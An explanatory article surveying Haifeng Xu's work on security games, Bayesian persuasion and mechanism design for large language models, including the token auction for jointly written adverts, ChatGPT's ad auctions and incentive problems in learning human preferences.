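# Haifeng Xu on mechanism design and incentive alignment for large language models

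## Who Haifeng Xu is, and the ideas the work rests on

Haifeng Xu is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who works on machine learning and economics. Most of his papers concern a computer system that depends on people or programs with their own goals, such as an attacker who watches a patrol, a video maker who wants to be recommended, or a firm with data to sell. Mechanism design is an economic theory for such situations. Since 2023, Xu and several co-authors have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

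Xu earned a mathematics degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, a master's at the University of Waterloo and, in 2018, a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California. His doctoral advisers were Milind Tambe, who applies game theory to security, and Shaddin Dughmi, who studies algorithms. His dissertation received an honourable mention from SIGecom, the economics and computation group of the computing society ACM. After a postdoctoral year at Harvard, he became an assistant professor at the University of Virginia in August 2019, according to the university's *Haifeng Xu* page. In 2022 he moved to the University of Chicago, which now lists him as an associate professor and director of the SIGMA lab, short for Strategic IntelliGence for Machine Agents.

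Haifeng Xu is a common name. The *Haifeng Xu* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, mixes papers on auctions and persuasion with papers on roller bearings and wheat fields. A different Haifeng Xu teaches information systems in Shanghai.

### Mechanisms, bids and language models

A mechanism is a rule that turns what participants report or bid into an outcome and, often, payments. Auctions and voting rules are both mechanisms. Mechanism design means choosing such a rule so that self-interested behaviour leads to a result the designer wants. The designer usually has to ask participants what they want, and they may have reasons not to answer truthfully. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no participant gains by misreporting.

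The textbook example is the second-price auction. Suppose an advertising slot is worth $10 to Ann and $7 to Ben. Each hands in a sealed bid, the higher bid wins, and the winner pays the other bid. If both bid honestly, Ann wins, pays $7 and comes out $3 ahead. A bid of $8 would have got her the same deal, because her own bid doesn't set the price, and a bid of $6 would have lost her the slot. Ben could win by bidding $11, but then he would pay $10 for something worth $7 to him. If winners paid their own bids, Ann would do better to guess Ben's bid and go just above it. A second-price payment is the lowest bid that would still have won the better outcome, so bidders have no reason to guess.

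A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step it computes a next-token distribution, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the tokens that could come next. After "The hotel is" it might give 20% to "near", 10% to "clean" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Anyone who can shift those probabilities can influence the text, and bidders pay for that influence in the token auction that Xu and four co-authors proposed in 2023.

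Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. This method assumes that raters report their preferences truthfully. But a rater who cares what the finished model will say might gain by exaggerating, much as a bidder might.

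### Patrols, leaks and warnings

Xu's doctoral work was on security games, in which a defender has too few guards to protect every target from an attacker. The defender first commits to a random patrol. After long surveillance, the attacker knows how often each target is guarded but not where the guards are today, and hits the one target where it expects to gain the most. *Information as A Double-Edged Sword in Strategic Interactions* (2018), the University of Waterloo's announcement of a talk Xu gave as a doctoral candidate, describes two threads in the work: using information to one's own advantage, and limiting the damage when information leaks to an adversary. It also mentions software delivered to the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on US flights.

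Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, show why leaks matter with a small example of four targets and two guards. An attack on an unguarded target gives the defender a payoff of −2 at targets 1 and 2, and −1 at targets 3 and 4. Catching the attacker gives the defender a payoff of 1 at the first two targets and 2 at the others. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Without leaks, the defender should cover targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third each, for an expected payoff of zero.

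Many rotas produce those frequencies. The simplest puts the guards on targets 1 and 2 two days in three, and on targets 3 and 4 on the remaining days. If the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard, this rota reveals where both guards are, and the defender's expected payoff drops to −4/3. A rota with the same frequencies but more varied pairings gives −8/9. The best possible payoff is −1/3, and the rota that achieves it uses different frequencies. It keeps one guard on target 1 every day, so the attacker learns nothing by looking there, and rotates the other among the remaining three targets.

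The defender therefore can no longer plan for each target separately. The plan has to specify how often guards cover each *pair* of targets at once, and Xu and colleagues proved that optimising over pairs is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of targets. They proved this by showing that a fast method for planning patrols would also find the most densely connected group of a given size in any network, a problem already known to be NP-hard. If only a few targets can leak, most of the difficulty goes away, because a planner can try every way of guarding those few and then fill in the rest.

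The other thread is information design, or Bayesian persuasion, which means choosing what to reveal to a rational decision maker in order to influence the decision. In the standard model, developed by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a sender publicly commits to a rule for what to reveal before learning the facts. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and does whatever then looks best.

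In 2015, *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, by Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, applied this idea to air marshals. In an example with four marshals and ten equally important flights, each flight has a marshal with probability 0.4. An attacker gains 1 by attacking an unguarded flight, loses 1 by attacking a guarded one, and gets 0 by retreating, which the attacker does when indifferent. With no signal, attacking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so the attacker always attacks.

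Suppose the captain announces a marshal whenever there is one, and also on two-thirds of the flights without one. Out of 100 flights that the attacker boards, 40 have a marshal, and the captain announces it on all of them. On the 60 without a marshal, the captain makes the same announcement on 40 and stays silent on 20. The announcement is true in 40 cases out of 80, which makes attacking after it worth exactly zero, so the attacker retreats. When the captain is silent, which happens 20% of the time, the attacker knows the flight is unguarded and attacks. The defender can't bluff more often than this and still deter the attacker. If the captain announced a marshal on every flight, the announcement would carry no information and the attacker would attack every time.

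In the paper's example, the defender loses 2 if an attack succeeds and gains 1 if it is foiled. The announcements cut the defender's expected loss from 0.8 to 0.4, while the attacker's expected payoff stays at 0.2. The improvement is proportionally much larger when the defender has almost enough marshals. With 99 marshals for 200 flights, the expected loss falls from 0.515 to 0.02.

It doesn't always work. Write D<sub>g</sub> and D<sub>u</sub> for the defender's payoff when the attacked target is guarded and unguarded, A<sub>g</sub> and A<sub>u</sub> for the attacker's, and U for what the attacker expects from attacking without a signal. Xu and colleagues proved that signalling strictly helps the defender exactly when

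U × (D<sub>g</sub>A<sub>u</sub> − A<sub>g</sub>D<sub>u</sub>) < 0.

For the flights this is 0.2 × (1 − 2) = −0.2, so signalling helps. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the term in brackets is zero and signalling is useless. There has to be some outcome that both sides would rather avoid, here an attack that is nearly worthless to the attacker but damaging to the defender. If the signs are reversed, the defender can gain by luring in an attacker who would otherwise have stayed away, for instance with a decoy.

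The model also relies on strong assumptions about both players. The attacker must know the announcement rule, reason correctly from it, and be unable to spot the marshal directly. The defender must stick to the rule even when another bluff would be convenient. The paper defends this last assumption by arguing that an attacker who stops trusting the signals will ignore them, which seems right for a defender who plays many times. The theorem can't show whether a real attacker would make the necessary calculations.

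Xu, Freeman and colleagues later extended the model to attackers who also have private information. The defender must then make each type of attacker willing to listen to the signal meant for that type, which is an incentive compatibility constraint like those in auction design.

### How hard it is to persuade well

When the sender wants the receiver to take one particular action, two signals are enough and the best rule can be worked out by hand. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) studies what happens when the receiver has many options. In its example, a financial adviser advises an investor who is choosing between two stocks, each equally likely to be poor, solid or flashy. The investor wants short-term returns, which are 0 for a poor stock, slightly over 1 for a solid one and 2 for a flashy one. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for a solid stock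 and 0 for the others. If the adviser reveals everything, the investor picks a flashy stock whenever there is one, and the expected long-term return is 1/3. Revealing nothing also gives 1/3. The adviser does better by recommending the solid stock when there is exactly one and otherwise picking at random. Following this advice is slightly better for the investor than ignoring it, and the expected long-term return rises to 5/9, the probability that at least one stock is solid.

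A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, finds the best rule in general, but it needs a variable for every combination of state and action. With 50 stocks, each of which can be one of three types, there are 3<sup>50</sup> states. Dughmi and Xu showed that the difficulty of finding the best rule depends on how the options relate to one another. If the payoffs of all the options are independent draws from the same distribution, an algorithm finds the optimal rule exactly in polynomial time. The method treats the options as bidders in an auction for a single item and uses a theorem about which auctions are feasible. This analogy fails when the options are independent but have different distributions. Computing the sender's best expected payoff is then #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, and nobody knows how to do that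 in polynomial time.

That hardness result applies to finding the exact optimum. The paper's algorithm needs only samples from the distribution, however complicated, to get within any chosen margin of the best payoff, provided the receiver accepts recommendations that may be worse than the best option by a similarly small margin. Later researchers built on the paper, and *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) calls it seminal.

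Xu's public description of information design is more optimistic than the formal model. He told the UChicago Data Science Institute in 2022 that it means using information strategically so that it can "improve a system's total welfare". It can do that, and in the flights example nobody ends up worse off. But the sender in these models maximises their own payoff. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's original example, which Dughmi and Xu retell, a prosecutor faces a judge who believes that one defendant in three is guilty. By claiming guilt for every guilty defendant and just under half of the innocent ones, the prosecutor gets convictions in almost two-thirds of cases. Nearly half of those convicted are innocent, and the judge is right about as often as if the prosecutor had said nothing and every defendant had gone free. Whether persuasion benefits anyone besides the persuader depends on the payoffs,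 which matters more now that Xu has begun studying persuasion by language models.

All of the above also assumes that the sender knows the odds. *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021) drops that assumption. In its motivating example, a platform recommends videos from a new channel without knowing how good the channel tends to be. The platform sees each video's quality before deciding whether to recommend it, so it learns the distribution of quality as it goes, but it wants users to be right to follow every recommendation. Recommending only what is best for the user would ensure this, but may give up much of what the platform could have earned.

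Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate distributions consistent with the videos seen so far. In each round it uses the rule that is best for the platform among those that would be persuasive under *every* candidate. This caution reduces the platform's payoff, and the central step of the proof shows that the loss grows at most in proportion to the size of the candidate set. After t observations the uncertainty is roughly 1/√t, which adds up to order √T over T rounds. More precisely, under some regularity conditions and with high probability, the regret (the shortfall against a platform that knew the distribution from the start) is at most of order √(T log T), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Zu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat order √T, even with much looser requirements on persuasiveness, so the guarantee for this model is optimal up to the logarithmic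 factor.

### Machine learning for economics, and the reverse

*The Economics of Machine Learning* (Xu, 2023), a survey of his lab's research, divides the work into two themes. The first, machine learning for economics, covers algorithms that learn to act among other self-interested parties. It includes work on learning to persuade, on recommendation platforms, and on attackers who fake their preferences to mislead a defender who is trying to learn them. In another problem the lab studied, players should drop any action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, then drop any that becomes inferior as a result, and so on. Xu and two co-authors proved that standard learning algorithms can need exponentially many rounds to complete this seemingly easy process. Their replacement gradually discounts old rewards and needs only polynomially many rounds when all players use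 it.

The second theme, economics for machine learning, applies economic principles to classifiers whose subjects alter their own data to get a better decision, to the pricing of data and trained models, and to the field's own peer review. Xu describes peer review as badly strained. An experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 suggested that about half or more of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a different set of referees. The statistician Weijie Su had proposed asking authors to rank their own submissions and then adjusting the referees' scores to fit the ranking. Xu, Su and two colleagues extended this to papers with several authors. Under certain conditions, honest ranking is an equilibrium, meaning that no author gains by lying as long as the others are honest. This is a weaker guarantee than in the second-price auction, where Ann should bid honestly whatever Ben does.

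According to the survey, a large social media platform was testing the lab's reward schemes for content creators on live traffic. Xu calls the first three weeks "very promising" but gives no figures. The peer review mechanism was still under discussion with conference organisers.

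## The token auction: selling influence over what a language model writes

Suppose an airline and a beach resort both want to advertise to someone planning a trip to Hawaii. An ordinary auction for a single slot would show only the higher bidder's advert. A language model can instead write one advert for both the flight and the stay, and both firms might pay for that. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) propose an auction that decides, one token at a time, how much each firm influences the joint text and what it pays.

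Xu worked on the paper as visiting faculty at Google Research, where his four co-authors were employed. The names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who contributed what. The paper won the best paper award at The Web Conference in 2024.

### Bidding without stating a value

Advertisers can't report what every possible text is worth to them, as the textbook approach would require. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible texts of just ten tokens, too many for any firm to price. An advertiser's language model can't supply the prices either. It may give "paradise" a higher probability than "beach", but the probabilities don't measure how many dollars the difference is worth.

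Dütting and colleagues ask each advertiser only for access to a language model that writes the way the advertiser likes and a single number as a bid. At every step, the auctioneer reads each model's next-token distribution and merges them with an aggregation function, a rule that gives more weight to higher bids. The auctioneer then draws a token from the merged distribution, works out the payments and adds the token to the text.

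The auction treats the model's own distribution, p, as the bidder's ideal, but it also needs some idea of how the bidder ranks other distributions. If the ideal over two tokens is p = (0.6, 0.4), the bidder should prefer (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), because both give the first token too much probability and (0.7, 0.3) is closer to the ideal. It's unclear whether the bidder would prefer (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to the ideal, or (0.8, 0.2), which gives more probability to the bidder's favourite token.

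The paper's definition of *robust preferences* ranks only the clear cases. A bidder robustly prefers distribution q to q′ if, for every token t,

|q(t) − p(t)| ≤ |q′(t) − p(t)| and (q(t) − p(t)) × (q′(t) − p(t)) ≥ 0.

The first condition means that, for every token, q is at least as close to the ideal as q′ is, and the second means that the two are never on opposite sides of it. The definition leaves all other pairs unranked. Results based on it therefore hold for any bidder who agrees with the rankings it does make, however that bidder ranks the other pairs.

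### What the equivalence theorem proves

Dütting and colleagues then set two requirements for a reasonable auction. Payment monotonicity requires that, with the other bids fixed, a bidder pays more with one bid than with another exactly when it produces a distribution the bidder prefers. Otherwise the bidder could look for a bid that buys a better distribution for less money. Consistent aggregation requires that if a bid of 5 gets a bidder a strictly better distribution than a bid of 3 against some set of rival bids, it never gets a worse one against another set.

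They prove that any auction meeting both requirements is equivalent to one with a *monotone* aggregation function, in which raising a bid never makes the distribution worse for the bidder. Two auctions are equivalent in this sense if they produce the same distributions and payments once the bids are renumbered. For instance, if smaller bids bought more influence, reversing the bid scale would give an equivalent monotone auction.

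Payments are numbers, so it is always possible to say which of two is larger. Payment monotonicity carries that ranking over to the distributions, which means a bidder must be able to compare any two distributions that their own bids could produce. That is a demanding condition when so many pairs are unranked. It rules out, for example, an auction in which a higher bid moves our first bidder from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). Consistency then ensures that the ranking of bids doesn't depend on the rivals, and the last step is to renumber the bids in that order. (The paper allows only fractions as bids, because this step can fail if every real number is allowed.)

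The theorem implies that a designer need only consider monotone aggregation functions. The paper calls it a revelation principle, after the classic result that a designer can restrict attention to mechanisms in which participants report honestly. This version is weaker because the bidders never state a value, honestly or otherwise, and the theorem doesn't identify a best bid.

### Paying the second price for a token

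To charge a second-price payment for a token, the auctioneer has to know which token a lower bid would have produced, and ordinary random sampling doesn't determine this. Dütting and colleagues solve the problem with a method called stable sampling.

Suppose the next token is either "flight" or "beach". The airline's model gives them probabilities p<sub>1</sub> = (0.8, 0.2) and the resort's gives p<sub>2</sub> = (0.3, 0.7). Both firms bid 1, and the auctioneer averages the distributions in proportion to the bids, which gives (0.55, 0.45). If the airline had bid nothing, the result would have been the resort's distribution, so the airline's bid cuts the probability of "beach" from 0.7 to 0.45.

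The auctioneer draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and writes "beach" if r is below the probability of "beach", and "flight" otherwise. The airline pays nothing if r is under 0.45, because the word is "beach" despite its bid, or if r is over 0.7, because the word would have been "flight" anyway. Between those numbers, the bid changed the word, and the airline pays the lowest bid that would have changed it, which is 0.25 when r is 0.6 and about 0.67 when r is 0.5. Averaged over all values of r, the airline pays about 0.097 per token, and by symmetry so does the resort. If the airline bids 3 instead, the probabilities become 0.675 for "flight" and 0.325 for "beach", and its expected payment rises to about 0.318.

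The sampling is stable because, for a fixed r, raising the bid can change the token at most once, from one the bidder gets too often to one the bidder gets too rarely. The paper proves that a method like this exists for any monotone aggregation function and any number of tokens. The expected payment is the same whichever stable method the auctioneer uses:

z(b) = ½ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>b</sup> ( ‖q(b′) − p‖ − ‖q(b) − p‖ ) db′,

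where q(b) is the merged distribution when the bidder bids b, and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences over all tokens. In words, bidders pay for how far their bid moved the distribution towards their ideal. The published formula has the two distances the other way round, which would make every payment negative, but the order here follows from the proof.

With only two tokens, honest bidding is best, as in a second-price auction for a single item. Suppose that getting "flight" instead of "beach" is worth exactly 1 to the airline. A bid of 1 raises the probability of "flight" by 0.25 and costs 0.097, for a net gain of 0.153. Bidding 3 leaves a gain of only 0.057, and bidding 0.5 leaves 0.131. With a real vocabulary, swapping "beach" for "flight" may be worth a lot to the airline and swapping "lovely" for "sunny" almost nothing, but the same bid has to cover both. The second-price payments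 therefore no longer guarantee that honest bidding is best.

Stable sampling also works for only one bidder at a time. In one of the paper's counterexamples, two bidders share the same tastes, and if neither bids, the text contains token 1 or token 2, each half the time. If only the first bidder raises their bid, token 3 replaces token 1. If only the second does, token 3 replaces token 2. If both do, the text contains token 3 or token 4. A random draw that started at token 1 must then end at token 3 if the first bidder raised their bid first, but at token 4 if the second did, and no single procedure can satisfy both requirements. The auctioneer can still compute everyone's expected payment, but can't always use the same draw to explain to all the bidders which word their money changed.

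### Two ways to merge the models

The weighted average in the example is the linear rule, q = Σ b<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub> / Σ b<sub>i</sub>. The log-linear rule instead averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the result to add up to 1. Dütting and colleagues derive both rules from the way developers train language models. They use the KL divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), a standard measure of how badly q predicts tokens drawn from p.

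If each bidder trained a model on its own dataset, the linear rule would give the same result as training one new model on the pooled datasets, weighted by the bids. It minimises Σ b<sub>i</sub>D(p<sub>i</sub>‖q), which corresponds to the loss in ordinary pre-training. If all bidders instead started from the same model and applied RLHF (which, according to the paper, assumes honest raters) with different reward functions, the log-linear rule would give the same result as training that model once on the bid-weighted average of the rewards. It minimises Σ b<sub>i</sub>D(q‖p<sub>i</sub>). Both derivations assume that training reaches its optimum.

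Only the linear rule is monotone under robust preferences, although the two formulas look similar. The paper's counterexample for the log-linear rule has three tokens, with p<sub>1</sub> = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and p<sub>2</sub> = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), so both bidders want the first token half the time. With equal bids, the rule takes √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 for the first token and √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2 for each of the others. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives (5/9, 2/9, 2/9). So when bidder 1 raises their bid from zero to match bidder 2's, the first token's probability rises from the 0.5 that both bidders want to 5/9, while the other two move in bidder 1's favour. Bidder 1 may well be happier overall, but that doesn't follow from robust preferences, so the second-price construction no longer applies.

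The linear rule also takes less computation, because the auctioneer can pick one bidder at random, with probability proportional to their bid, and draw the token from that bidder's model alone. Calculating the payments still requires every model's distribution.

### The demonstration on Bard

Dütting and colleagues tried both rules on a custom version of Google's Bard chatbot that exposed its token probabilities. The two bidders were the same model with different prompts. One prompt asked for a one-sentence advert for a flight to Hawaii with "Alpha Airlines", and the other asked for one for a holiday there at the "Beta Resort". They varied the airline's share of the total bids from 100% to 0%.

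| Airline's share of the bids | Linear rule | Log-linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Airline only | Airline only |
| 75% | Both | Airline only |
| 60% and 55% | Both | Airline only |
| 50% and 45% | Both | Both |
| 40% | Both | Resort only |
| 25% and 0% | Resort only | Resort only |

The linear rule produced a joint advert over a much wider range. At equal bids, the text advertised an Alpha Airlines flight to Hawaii and a free fourth night at the Beta Resort, although the prompts did not mention free nights. Other texts offered 20% off flights and a week's stay for $1,000. An advertiser would presumably have to honour or apologise for such offers.

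In a second test the bidders were rivals, the "Beta Resort" and the "Gamma Hotel", and each text named only one business. The preferred brand changed when the bids were roughly equal, but the linear rule also mixed up the names. At 50% it produced a "Gamma Resort" and at 45% a "Beta Hotel", neither of which exists. At 40% it went back to the Gamma Hotel, although Beta had the larger bid. Invented names are to be expected when a weighted coin toss decides whose model supplies each token, since one model can write "Gamma" and the other can continue with "Resort". Dütting and colleagues expect that training for the task would fix this.

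These are a handful of sample texts. The demonstration didn't score their quality, charge payments or let anyone bid strategically, so it illustrates the merging but doesn't test the auction.

### What the auction takes for granted

The biggest assumption is that the auctioneer can query the bidders' true models. Suppose the airline instead submits a model that always writes "flight". With both bids at 1, the mix becomes (0.65, 0.35), which is closer to the airline's real ideal of (0.8, 0.2), and the airline's expected payment is about 0.135. To get the same mix with its true model, the airline would have to bid 2.33 and pay about 0.252, nearly twice as much.

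Dütting and colleagues consider such manipulation implausible because language models are too opaque for an advertiser to work out which false distribution would lead to a better text. That seems right for subtle manipulation. But in their own demonstration a bidder's model is just a prompt, and any advertiser could write a pushier one. The resulting text might be pushier than the advertiser wants if rivals bid little, but the advertiser would soon discover that by trial and error.

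The paper's second assumption is that influence can be sold word by word, which looks odd because advertisers care about the finished text. The paper defends this by saying that language models themselves "do not reason about full pieces of text, nor do they plan ahead". That view was common in 2023 but hasn't held up. In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming verse, often chose candidate rhymes before starting the line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a different line leading to a different rhyme. Many newer models also plan openly by writing out their reasoning before they answer.

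A model that plans still outputs a next-token distribution, so the auction can still run. But planning weakens the claim that this distribution is the bidder's ideal. Such a model picks each token to suit the text it would write next, and in the auction a rival's model may write that text instead. For example, an airline could pay for the first half of a sentence and the resort's model could write the rest.

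### Auctions for whole texts

Later designs avoid this by working with larger pieces of text. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) proposes a mechanism called MOSAIC, which draws several samples from one reference model. Its payments give advertisers a reason to reveal their preferences truthfully, a kind of guarantee the token auction lacks. But advertisers have to report how much they like different outputs. Dütting and colleagues thought a similar requirement was unrealistic, though it seems less so when there are only a few candidate outputs.

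*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a more conventional design. An auction module sets each advert's prominence and price, and a language model then writes a summary that gives each advert its assigned prominence. The auction theory stays close to what search engines already use. The weak point is that advertisers get the prominence they paid for only if the model follows its instructions, which Dubey and colleagues rely on prompting to ensure.

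*Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) makes the more practical objection that bidding on every token takes far more communication than bidding once on a finished output. This is partly unfair, since an advertiser in the token auction can leave the same bid in place for the whole text. But pricing still requires a distribution from each bidder for each token, so a 50-token advert with ten bidders takes 500 distributions, compared with 50 for a single model writing alone.

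### How ChatGPT sells adverts in 2026

When the token auction paper came out, advertising in chatbots was mostly a future possibility. By 31 August 2026, adverts in ChatGPT were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

OpenAI auctions advertising space below ChatGPT's answers, not influence over their wording. Its help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" that selects among adverts, which have a headline, description and image. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one language model interprets the conversation and picks candidate adverts, an auction tool sets the placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction. This arrangement is much closer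 to Dubey and colleagues' division of labour than to the token auction.

OpenAI has also promised, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that adverts "don't change ChatGPT answers". Letting advertisers' models help write the answer would break that promise, but Dütting and colleagues had in mind a space reserved for commercial content, and a jointly written advert could appear below the answer like any other. The nearest thing so far is a small test, described in MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*, that puts several advertisers in one sponsored placement. The airline and the resort could share such a placement, but they would not be writing a sentence together. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an advert chat with that business's own agent. One advertiser gets the whole conversation, much as the highest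 bidder writes everything in the simple design that the token auction was meant to improve on.

OpenAI has since moved further from the textbook second-price auction. Advertisers used to set the most they would pay per click or per thousand views. Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* that these options would change from 9 November, and Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets* that targets for the average cost would replace them. The usual argument for honest bidding doesn't carry over to an average-cost target. A firm that values each click at $5 and sets $5 as its target might get half its clicks at $2 and half at $8, and make no profit. With a maximum bid of $5, it would have bought only the $2 clicks.

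## Alignment as an incentive problem: feedback, preferences and strategic data

Dütting and colleagues contrast their auction with RLHF, which assumes its raters are "genuine". The main challenge for their auction is "potential incentive misalignment" among the parties whose preferences it collects.

To align a model with what people want, developers have to make it follow a given set of preferences, which is the purpose of RLHF. They also have to learn those preferences from people who may gain by distorting them, which is a mechanism design problem. Xu has co-written papers on both problems, but some that seem to be about dishonest feedback are about honest mistakes.

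If a developer averages raters' scores, the result depends on who is willing to exaggerate. Suppose three raters decide how blunt a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their ideal scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Honest reports give a mean of 0.43. The third rater can report 1 instead, which raises the mean to 0.57, much closer to 0.6. The first rater can then report 0, which lowers it to 0.5.

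The median of the honest reports is 0.5, and the third rater's report of 1 doesn't change it. That rater could move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would make the result worse for them. Honesty is therefore best whatever the others do, as in the second-price auction. But the median doesn't reflect how much each rater cares. If blunt answers hurt the first rater and the other two hardly mind them, the result is still 0.5. The argument also works only when the options lie along a line, and whole answers differ in many ways at once.

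### Raters who misjudge their own tastes

Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study raters who don't know exactly what they like. In each round, a system shows a user two options and learns only which one the user picks. If μ(a) is the true value of option a to the user, the user picks a over a′ with probability

σ(μ(a) − μ(a′) + c),

where σ is a rising curve between 0 and 1 and c is the user's error. With the common logistic curve, an option that is better by 1 wins 73% of the time, and an error of −1 turns the choice into a coin toss.

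The errors can follow any pattern, even a malicious one, but in round t they can't exceed a constant times t<sup>ρ−1</sup>, for some ρ between 0 and 1. This limit shrinks over time because people are assumed to learn their own tastes with practice. The largest possible error falls to a tenth of its initial size after 100 rounds if ρ is 0.5, and after 10,000 rounds if ρ is 0.75.

Cheng and colleagues prove that in the worst case every algorithm has a regret of at least order d × max(√T, T<sup>ρ</sup>) over T rounds, where d is the number of dimensions along which the options vary. Their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. It adjusts its choices in the direction that users seem to prefer, and takes smaller steps when ρ is larger so that misleading answers do less damage. When ρ is at most 0.5, regret grows no faster than it would with perfect raters.

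Surprisingly, errors do this much harm even when they fade. Earlier studies found bounds of the same order for errors that need not fade, given the same total amount of error. Cheng and colleagues call this only a hint that the two problems are equally hard, because those studies used different kinds of options and utilities. Their proof uses hypothetical users with opposite tastes whose small errors make their feedback identical, so the system can't tell which user it is serving.

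The algorithm needs to know ρ to choose its step size. When ρ is unknown, smaller steps protect against more errors but slow down learning when the feedback is accurate, and the paper proves that this trade-off is unavoidable for its algorithm. All the experiments used simulated users. Over 100,000 rounds, regret grew no faster than the theory predicts. When the algorithms didn't know ρ, an older heuristic with no guarantee did about as well as the new method.

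The paper distinguishes misperception from manipulation. A rater with an agenda has no reason to improve with practice. If reporting 1 serves that agenda at first, it probably still does much later. A distortion that never fades corresponds to ρ = 1, where the regret bound grows in proportion to T, so there is no guarantee that the system ever learns what the rater really wants.

Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, also assume that feedback is noisy but honest. They leave the language model's weights unchanged and learn a user's tastes from reactions to finished texts, while choosing each text token by token. This is infeasible in general because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. They therefore assume that adding the same token to two equally long texts never widens the gap in how much the user likes them. Under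 this and some further conditions, always choosing the best next token is nearly optimal, and regret grows only slightly faster than √T. The assumption can fail. For example, a user may like "The room is very" and "The room is not" equally until the next word is "clean". The paper also presents an algorithm that looks several tokens ahead and relies on a weaker assumption.

### Paying for information and charging for bias

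*Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) deals more directly with dishonest reports than Xu's other papers on learning from feedback and preferences. Its participants have their own preferences and also have information that everyone else needs.

For example, suppose two travel sites supply data to a chatbot that suggests a hotel budget. Nobody knows the right budget for the user, ω. The first site wants the suggestion to be $40 above ω, and the second wants it to equal ω. Each site's loss is the square of the distance between the suggestion and what it wants. The suggestion with the smallest expected total loss is $20 above the best estimate of ω from both sites' data. The first site can push the suggestion higher by exaggerating the bias it wants, or by claiming that hotels cost more than they do.

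Bergemann and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, no payments based only on the sites' reports can make it best for the sites to report both their preferences and their data honestly. Each kind of honesty requires payments of a particular mathematical form, and no formula has both forms as long as each site's data affects the estimate.

They settle the payments later. After the chatbot answers, the platform observes what the user does and estimates ω from that. It then pays each site an amount equal to everyone else's benefit, calculated from this estimate and the others' stated preferences, minus an amount the site can't influence. Each site's payoff then rises and falls with the group's total benefit, so if the others are honest, a site can't gain by distorting the suggestion. This extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a generalisation of the second-price auction.

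In the example, the first site can expect to receive

(E[ω | both sites' data] − E[ω | second site's data])² − 40²/4.

If its data moves the best estimate from $100 to $130, it earns 900 for the information and pays 400 for the bias, a net gain of 500. If its data adds nothing, it earns nothing and still pays the 400.

If the platform eventually observes ω, the mechanism works exactly. It also works with an estimate of ω that is right on average, if everyone's payoff is linear in ω. More generally, if the estimate converges on the truth as data accumulates, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks to zero at about the same rate. As with the guarantee for peer review, honesty is best only if the others are honest too. The guarantee also fails if one participant's payoff depends directly on another's preferences.

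The right data may not exist, either. Suppose an advertiser values a click at $10 and knows that one viewer in ten will click, while a rival values a click at $6 and gets clicks from three viewers in ten. The rival's advert is worth more per view, $1.80 against $1, so it should win. But if the winner pays the loser's value per click, the first advertiser can claim that every viewer would click, win the slot, pay $6 for each click and gain 40 cents per view on average. To set the right price, the platform would have to know how often people would have clicked on the advert it didn't show, which it can learn only from other auctions or outside sources.

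In the application to language models, the platform starts from its own model's distribution over texts, x<sub>0</sub>, and looks for one that raises the participants' total reward without moving too far from x<sub>0</sub>. With the KL divergence as the measure of distance, the best choice is

x(t) ∝ x<sub>0</sub>(t) × exp(R(t)/α),

where R(t) is the sum of everyone's expected rewards from text t and α sets the penalty for moving away. RLHF has a solution of the same form for a single reward. Bergemann and colleagues note that it optimises that reward "without considering incentives". In their mechanism, participants also pay for pulling the output away from the platform's own model.

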